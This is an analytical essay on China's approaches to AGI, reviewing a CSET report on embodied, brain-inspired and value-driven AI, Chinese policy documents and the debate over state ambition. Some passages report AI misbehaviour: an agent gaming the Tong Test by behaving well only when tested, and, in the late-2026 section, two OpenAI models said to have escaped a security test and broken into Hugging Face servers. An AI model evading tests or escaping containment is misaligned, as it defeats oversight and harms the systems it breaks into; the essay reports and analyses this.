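A world model learns by predicting what comes next, as an LLM does. The main difference is that the robot's own actions affect what data it gets. If a cup slips, the robot can try a firmer grip to test whether the first was too weak, while a system that only reads can learn the answer only if somebody wrote it down. Some robots have no separate world model and instead use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in images and an instruction and produces movements directly.

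In their December 2025 follow-up, Hannas and colleagues list several "theoretical advantages" of embodiment. They expect embodied systems to hallucinate less because their senses constrain them, to learn social intelligence from working with people, and to share what they learn over a network. Senses could plausibly reduce mistakes about physical surroundings, such as where a cup is, but it is hard to see how they would stop a robot from inventing a court case. Sharing what one system learns with others is useful, but LLMs already do it, since every copy of a model has the same parameters.

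The biggest practical obstacle is data. A robot can't gather experience faster than it can move, and its mistakes may break things. So Chinese centres are building large collections of robot data, and a state-backed centre in Shanghai aimed to have 10 million entries by the end of 2025. The Shanghai centre has a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with one codebase. Simulated practice is fast and safe, but simulators get details such as friction slightly wrong, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

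To measure academic interest in embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues counted papers on the subject from January 2022 to September 2025 in CSET's corpus and CNKI, a Chinese database. Tsinghua University had 43, Peking University 26, Zhejiang University 17 and Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics 16. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China had 15 each. The top twelve institutions had 199 in total, counting joint papers more than once, and the seven of them in Beijing had 131. Output rose from the second quarter of 2023 and spiked in the second quarter of 2025.

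These numbers are small for a field that Hannas and colleagues describe as part of China's AI mainstream. They report 297 embodied AI companies in Beijing's Haidian District alone. The search may have missed a lot, or much of the work may happen in companies that don't publish. The counts show growing interest but don't measure how well the robots work.

The report describes robots with impressive specifications, including a humanoid from Zhejiang with a precision of 0.1 mm, one from Chengdu that weighs only 25 kg, and one from Hefei that can reportedly make decisions autonomously. These specifications don't show how often a robot succeeds at an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar room, which is the figure that matters most for AGI. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well Chinese teams transfer skills from simulation to the real world. They also concede that embodiment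 alone "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots.

Many of these robots also depend on large models. Chinese engineers often divide the software into a "cerebrum", which understands instructions and plans, and a "cerebellum", which controls movement. The Beijing centre's platform uses large models for planning. The neuroscientist Pu Muming says that an LLM can serve as the robot's brain. Users of the Xialan S02, a humanoid receptionist made in Shenzhen, choose which company's LLM it runs on. A Chengdu team's Raydiculous-1 robot instead uses several small models so that it doesn't need heavy cloud computing.

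*TongSIM* (2025) directly tests LLMs as robot brains. It places LLMs that accept images in simulated homes and gives them eight types of task, including counting objects, building with blocks, setting a table and packing luggage. At each step, a model receives several camera views and chooses an action, until it finishes or runs out of time. It also receives a written list of the objects' names, colours and positions, which removes much of the visual work that today's models do worst. The test involves no retraining, so it covers perceiving and acting but not lasting learning.

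Chinese researchers use "embodied" for virtual environments as well as physical ones, so even Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 could count. The definition could also include a city. Hannas and colleagues, in their report on Wuhan, describe a "large-scale social simulator" built by the Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu is chief scientist. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society. Chen Shuo of BIGAI said in March 2025 that the simulator contained millions of simulated people and could forecast the long-term effects of policies. Hannas and colleagues think that AI could learn from this activity and grow into AGI. But Chen describes a planning tool, and a good forecast of traffic or population flow would not show that the system was generally intelligent.

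### Value-driven AI

Zhu thinks a general AI must be able to do an unlimited number of tasks, generate tasks for itself, and have values that drive it to do so. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, sets out these requirements and adds that the AI must understand causes and have a physical or virtual body. "Tong" is the first character of the Chinese term for AGI.

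They define a task as a change from one set of states to another, for example from any state in which a cup is empty to any in which it is full. A simulator can generate endless tasks by varying the objects, their positions and the people present. They argue that no fixed number of tasks is enough for generality, because if 100 tasks aren't enough, 101 won't be either.

This argument proves too much, because one could also use it to show that no number of grains makes a heap. In practice, Peng and colleagues accept that an examiner can only try a finite sample of tasks. An endless supply of tasks can also be narrow. A simulated home can produce any number of tasks that involve arranging cups, none of which requires a proof or a legal argument.

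A system that generates its own tasks needs some way to choose between them, and values provide one. Suppose it gives each possible state of a room a score for safety and another for tidiness. If it sees a cup at the edge of a table and predicts that moving the cup would raise the safety score, it takes on that task without being asked. In ordinary reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward that a system expects while pursuing a goal, but Peng and colleagues want preferences that persist whatever the task, such as preferring cooperation to competition.

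The Tong Test would grade a system on five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Each has five levels, based partly on child development. Values form a sixth scale, also with five levels, which runs from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. A system would get a separate score on each scale. Tasks can be described on the same scales, so cleaning a table might require level 2 vision, level 3 motor skills, level 3 reasoning and level 2 values.

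Peng and colleagues suggest that designers write some values into the system directly, such as a high value on human safety, and that it learn others from human feedback. A separate system would restrict what the AI may do. They want the AI to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations. But they don't explain what it should do when people in a society disagree, as even parents in the same home may about when a child is old enough to use sharp scissors.

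Checking the values is harder still. The examiner would put the AI in a room without instructions and see whether it, for example, moves the cup away from the edge. But an AI might move the cup because it values safety, because it likes tidy tables or because it has worked out that it is taking a test. If it leaves the cup alone, it may not care or may not have noticed. The examiner could distinguish some of these explanations by varying the scene, for example with a plastic cup or an untidy but safe table, but an AI that behaves well only when tested would still pass.

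Peng and colleagues propose this test and describe a platform for it, but they give no scores for any system. BIGAI also has a prototype agent, a simulated little girl called TongTong. The abstract of *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes an agent with its own desires and goals that learns continuously in simulated environments, but it gives no measurements. *TongSIM* has eight types of household task that can be used to measure performance, but the researchers set those tasks, so they can't show whether an AI would find worthwhile things to do by itself.

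In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel says he thinks standard test environments are useful for trying out unfinished systems, as long as nobody mistakes them for "definitive measurement devices". That seems right for the ability scales, but it may be too generous for the value scale until somebody shows that the scores predict how a system behaves outside the test.

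### Which of them would replace LLMs?

Zhu and Zeng Yi want to replace LLMs, and some of this research could in principle do so. Networks that learn from spike timing don't use next-token prediction or backpropagation, and value-driven AI would need a different source of goals. These two approaches also have the least evidence of general ability. Spiking language models trained from scratch depart only partly from LLMs, since they change the neurons but still learn by predicting the next token.

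The more capable alternatives build on LLMs. SpikingBrain2.0 is converted from Qwen, and many Chinese robots use a large model to understand instructions and plan. China's approaches to AGI are therefore less diverse than they look. If LLMs stopped improving, SpikingBrain would have no better models to build on and many robots would have no better planners, although work on movement and touch could continue.

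## What does the report tell us about China's AGI ambitions?

China is pursuing alternatives to LLMs, though many of them still rely on LLMs. Hannas and colleagues call it "dangerously misleading" to describe the race to AGI as a competition for data, chips, talent and energy, as analysts usually do, because this assumes that the US and China are taking the same approach. If AGI needs a body or a more brain-like design, an American lead in chips and model size may not decide who gets there first. Hannas and colleagues add that state direction may work better than the pursuit of profit, which favours quick wins.

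China could gain an advantage in this way only if its government wants AGI and spends heavily on alternatives to LLMs while Western developers neglect them.

### The policy record

The Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for the development of AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the follow-up was modest. An article in the *People's Daily* explained AGI as AI that can do many kinds of task. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects that aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

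In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI, alongside its measures for large models. In March 2024, the science official Wu Zhaohui said China should explore several paths, including robots, groups of cooperating machines and human-machine hybrids. A month later, Beijing's Haidian District published a three-year plan for embodied AI. That October, as Hannas and colleagues report in their follow-up, the National Library of Standards issued a grading scale for embodied AI, with AGI as the top level.

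In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in the annual Government Work Report for the first time. But it was one item on a list of promising industries, and AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the same Work Report also added large models and AI-enabled phones and computers.

The clearest national statement came in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan calls for innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarms of cooperating systems, and for researchers to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The AGI reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments,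 Johanna Costigan notes that the 2026 Government Work Report doesn't mention AGI, and infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

The sentence supports the claim that China is open to several paths, but they differ somewhat from those in the CSET report. Multimodal models and agents are mostly extensions of LLMs, and the sentence doesn't mention brain-inspired or value-driven AI. The plan also promotes general-purpose large models. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, notes in the DigiChina collection that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes on state-funded projects. That is hard to square with the idea that the state itself chooses which approaches to pursue.

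### Does the leadership want AGI?

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that both countries are "talking the same endgame". In the December 2025 follow-up, Hannas and colleagues add that Chinese scientists and policymakers see no contradiction between applying AI and seeking AGI. Suppose the state pays a carmaker to use robots that also record how thousands of objects behave when gripped, turned or dropped. If AGI needs that kind of experience, the subsidy also funds AGI research. A government that talks mainly about factories could therefore still be pursuing AGI.

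This is a good account of what some scientists hope for, but it would make almost any industrial policy count as AGI policy, including one by officials who only want cheaper cars. It would help to know whether the carmaker shares its data with anyone who trains general models.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, holds the opposite view. Chan (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI. The main national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. Spending plans also support this view. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years would probably try much harder to close that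 gap.

However, Chan also says that export controls and a lack of capital hold Chinese companies back, so their low spending on computing doesn't prove low ambition.

ChinaTalk staged a debate on this problem in 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer argues that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused. The Believer also cites a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but the programme covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

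But the debate was about whether China is *racing*. ChinaTalk asked whether Chinese leaders believe AI will surpass people at essentially everything within years rather than decades. A government could doubt that and still want AGI eventually, so the verdict is consistent with much of Hannas and Chang's claim.

Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the record best. On this account, the ambition comes from scientists and companies, who present their work as a way to meet the government's economic goals, and officials gradually adopt some of their ideas. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, spoke in 2024 of combining generalist and specialist models, and a similar idea appeared in the Five-Year Plan. Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

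Qian also argues that embodied AI is attractive because China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of factories. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was studying embodied AI in the 1980s, and CSET described China's brain-inspired research in 2020, two years before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The shortage probably made existing ideas more popular.

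These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chan describes the leaders' priorities, while Hannas and Chang rely heavily on what scientists say they want. It is unclear how much the leaders would give up for AGI, but so far there is little sign that it would be much.

### Signs of change in late 2026

Official discussion of very powerful AI became more serious in the second half of 2026, but it focused mainly on the dangers. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, described a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, but rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing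 has also released a safety framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. But it dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering".

*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, publishing an essay on AI governance in which Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the essay may reflect only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website advised governments to leave reasonable room for industrial innovation while keeping AI under human control.

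The essay is evidence against the Skeptic's 2025 remark that nobody in the leadership was "feeling the AGI". But leaders can fear a technology without planning to build it, and those who believe in an intelligence explosion might race towards it or hold back. Policy could also change again. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth, depending on how China sees its technological and economic position.

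Chinese companies have also changed how they talk about their work. Earlier in 2026, Qian found that some were automating AI research without describing it as a route to AGI. MiniMax, for example, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. By November, according to jacquesthibs, the heads of Chinese labs were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

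This is the LLM-based route that leading American labs are taking. Whatever else China is trying, its leading AI companies are competing with American ones on LLMs. Chinese commentators also compare models much as Americans do. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) calls LLMs the focus of AI competition and lists the benchmark rankings and parameter counts of Chinese models, including 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

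### Is AGI like solar power?

China's success with solar panels, which Hannas and colleagues use as a model for AGI, came from expanding production of a technology that already worked. Officials could also measure progress easily, since a better panel produced more electricity for less money. Jeremy Wallace, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 in 2025. Its manufacturers can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year.

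Officials have no such measure for judging whether a spiking network or a value-driven agent is closer to AGI. More money would pay for more attempts, but officials would still struggle to tell which ones to expand. Even for advanced chips, where engineers know what they are trying to make, Kendra Schaefer argues in the same collection that the state can do little more to speed up research.

Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes provinces rushing into AI and duplicating each other's projects, as they did with solar panels. Duplication is more wasteful in AI research, because a tenth laboratory with the same idea adds little to the range of approaches being tried, while a surplus factory still produces panels.

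The comparison works better for robot hardware. China already makes batteries, sensors and other parts that robots need, and Chan says Unitree built over 5,000 humanoids in 2025. China could dominate robot manufacturing without discovering how to make robots generally intelligent.

### Is the West a monoculture?

Western companies are also working on several of the alternatives. Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models, as Qian notes. Chan ranks Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the best at general-purpose models for robots, and says Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving cars, which Hannas and colleagues count as embodied AI. In the December follow-up, Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that Western scientists increasingly see embodiment as a promising successor to today's AI. Their example of a brain-inspired breakthrough, the Go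 program AlphaGo, came from DeepMind.

A weaker version of the charge is more convincing. LLMs attract most of the commercial money in the West, and few companies will pay for decades of work on spiking neurons. Public funding could help support that work.

Chinese labs also rushed to build LLMs after ChatGPT appeared, however, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Counts of companies don't settle which country is more diversified. Beijing's Haidian district has far more companies in embodied AI than the 90 or so that were developing large models there in 2024, but one innovation centre in Shanghai hosted 255 LLM companies in April 2025. A company may have five employees or fifty thousand, so these counts are a poor measure of where the money goes.

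### Does censorship push the state away from LLMs?

Hannas and colleagues also suggest a political motive for funding Zhu's approach. Nobody can fully inspect or predict an LLM, so censors can't be sure what it will say. They infer that the state probably prefers AI with built-in values, which would stay within the Party's limits and reinforce its ideology. They cite Zhu's statements and China's rules for generative AI, but no official who gives censorship as a reason for the funding.

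The state has approved LLMs on a large scale. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, and a 5% ceiling on refusals prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing to answer. This system can delay releases, and Baidu had to wait months for permission to open its chatbot to the public in 2023. But it suggests that officials see censorship as a manageable problem.

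The controls also seem to work fairly well. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found a trade-off between control and competence on open-ended questions, but judged that Chinese developers had struck a workable balance. According to ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), the Party also uses LLMs to automate censorship and improve surveillance. Waight and Yang (2026) found that state-coordinated media in the training data can affect a model's behaviour even when the state doesn't regulate that model.

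Some evidence supports the report. Takshashila Institution's *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026) shows that Zhipu's GLM 5.2, when accessed through the outside service OpenRouter, describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as a widely recognised massacre. Some of the censorship therefore seems to be applied outside the model, and the state loses that part once foreigners can run the model themselves. Chinese companies have kept releasing their models anyway, and Premier Li praised the country's open-source models in his 2026 report.

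Value-driven AI would probably not be easier to control, either. Zhu's design would learn some of its values from feedback, as LLMs do. It would also choose its own tasks, which should worry a government more than what a chatbot might say.

### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025, the month CSET published its report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models despite DeepSeek's smaller supply of chips. The report's list of Chinese LLM developers with declared AGI goals doesn't include DeepSeek.

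DeepSeek's R1 supports the report's warning against judging the race by chips alone. But R1, which came as a surprise, is a better-engineered LLM, not a brain-inspired or embodied system. DeepSeek also built it outside any state portfolio, with its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, paying for everything. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI". Qian reports that the company was betting on mathematics and code, multimodal AI and natural language, and had no clear interest in robots.

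The government's reaction fits Chan's account better than Hannas and Chang's, because officials welcomed an LLM company that wanted AGI but mostly asked for useful products. Liang met Premier Li and then President Xi within weeks, but ChinaTalk notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The work report that followed promoted the wide application of large models.

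### What evidence would settle the question?

Statements about AGI are weak evidence because people have reasons to exaggerate or hide their aims. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu himself says most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. Qian describes researchers who present AGI work as practical application. Evidence of what people do would be more useful.

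**Budgets** would help most if they showed spending on each approach. A large fund for brain-inspired research with no product due for ten years would be strong evidence for the CSET report's account. Chan describes a $138 billion state venture fund that has embodied AI as a key target, but if the money mostly buys factory robots, the fund fits his account as well as it fits the report's.

The allocation of **computing power** is stronger evidence, because two projects can't use the same chips at once. The Five-Year Plan proposes exploring very large computing clusters. Reserving them for a few huge LLM training runs would suggest that the state wants AGI but expects to reach it much as American companies do. Large allocations to spiking networks or world models would support Hannas and colleagues, and renting the chips to thousands of ordinary businesses would support Chan.

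Eight leading universities plan to offer degrees in embodied AI. Their graduates could end up studying how machines learn in general or programming warehouse robots. Hiring patterns would show which, and only the first would be strong evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

**Measured results** matter regardless of anyone's intentions. For example, testers could compare how often robots built using different approaches succeed at the same unfamiliar jobs. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It also recommends that the US government publish security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release.

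The CSET report recommends monitoring public sources, which can supply some of this information. Analysts can read papers, local plans, tenders and job advertisements. They can also download and test many Chinese models, which gives much better evidence of ability than a press release. Hannas and colleagues admit that the few analysts who read Chinese now get only a "fractional view". A larger effort could show how widespread doubts about LLMs are, but it would probably not uncover secret military projects or show how companies divide their chips among research teams.
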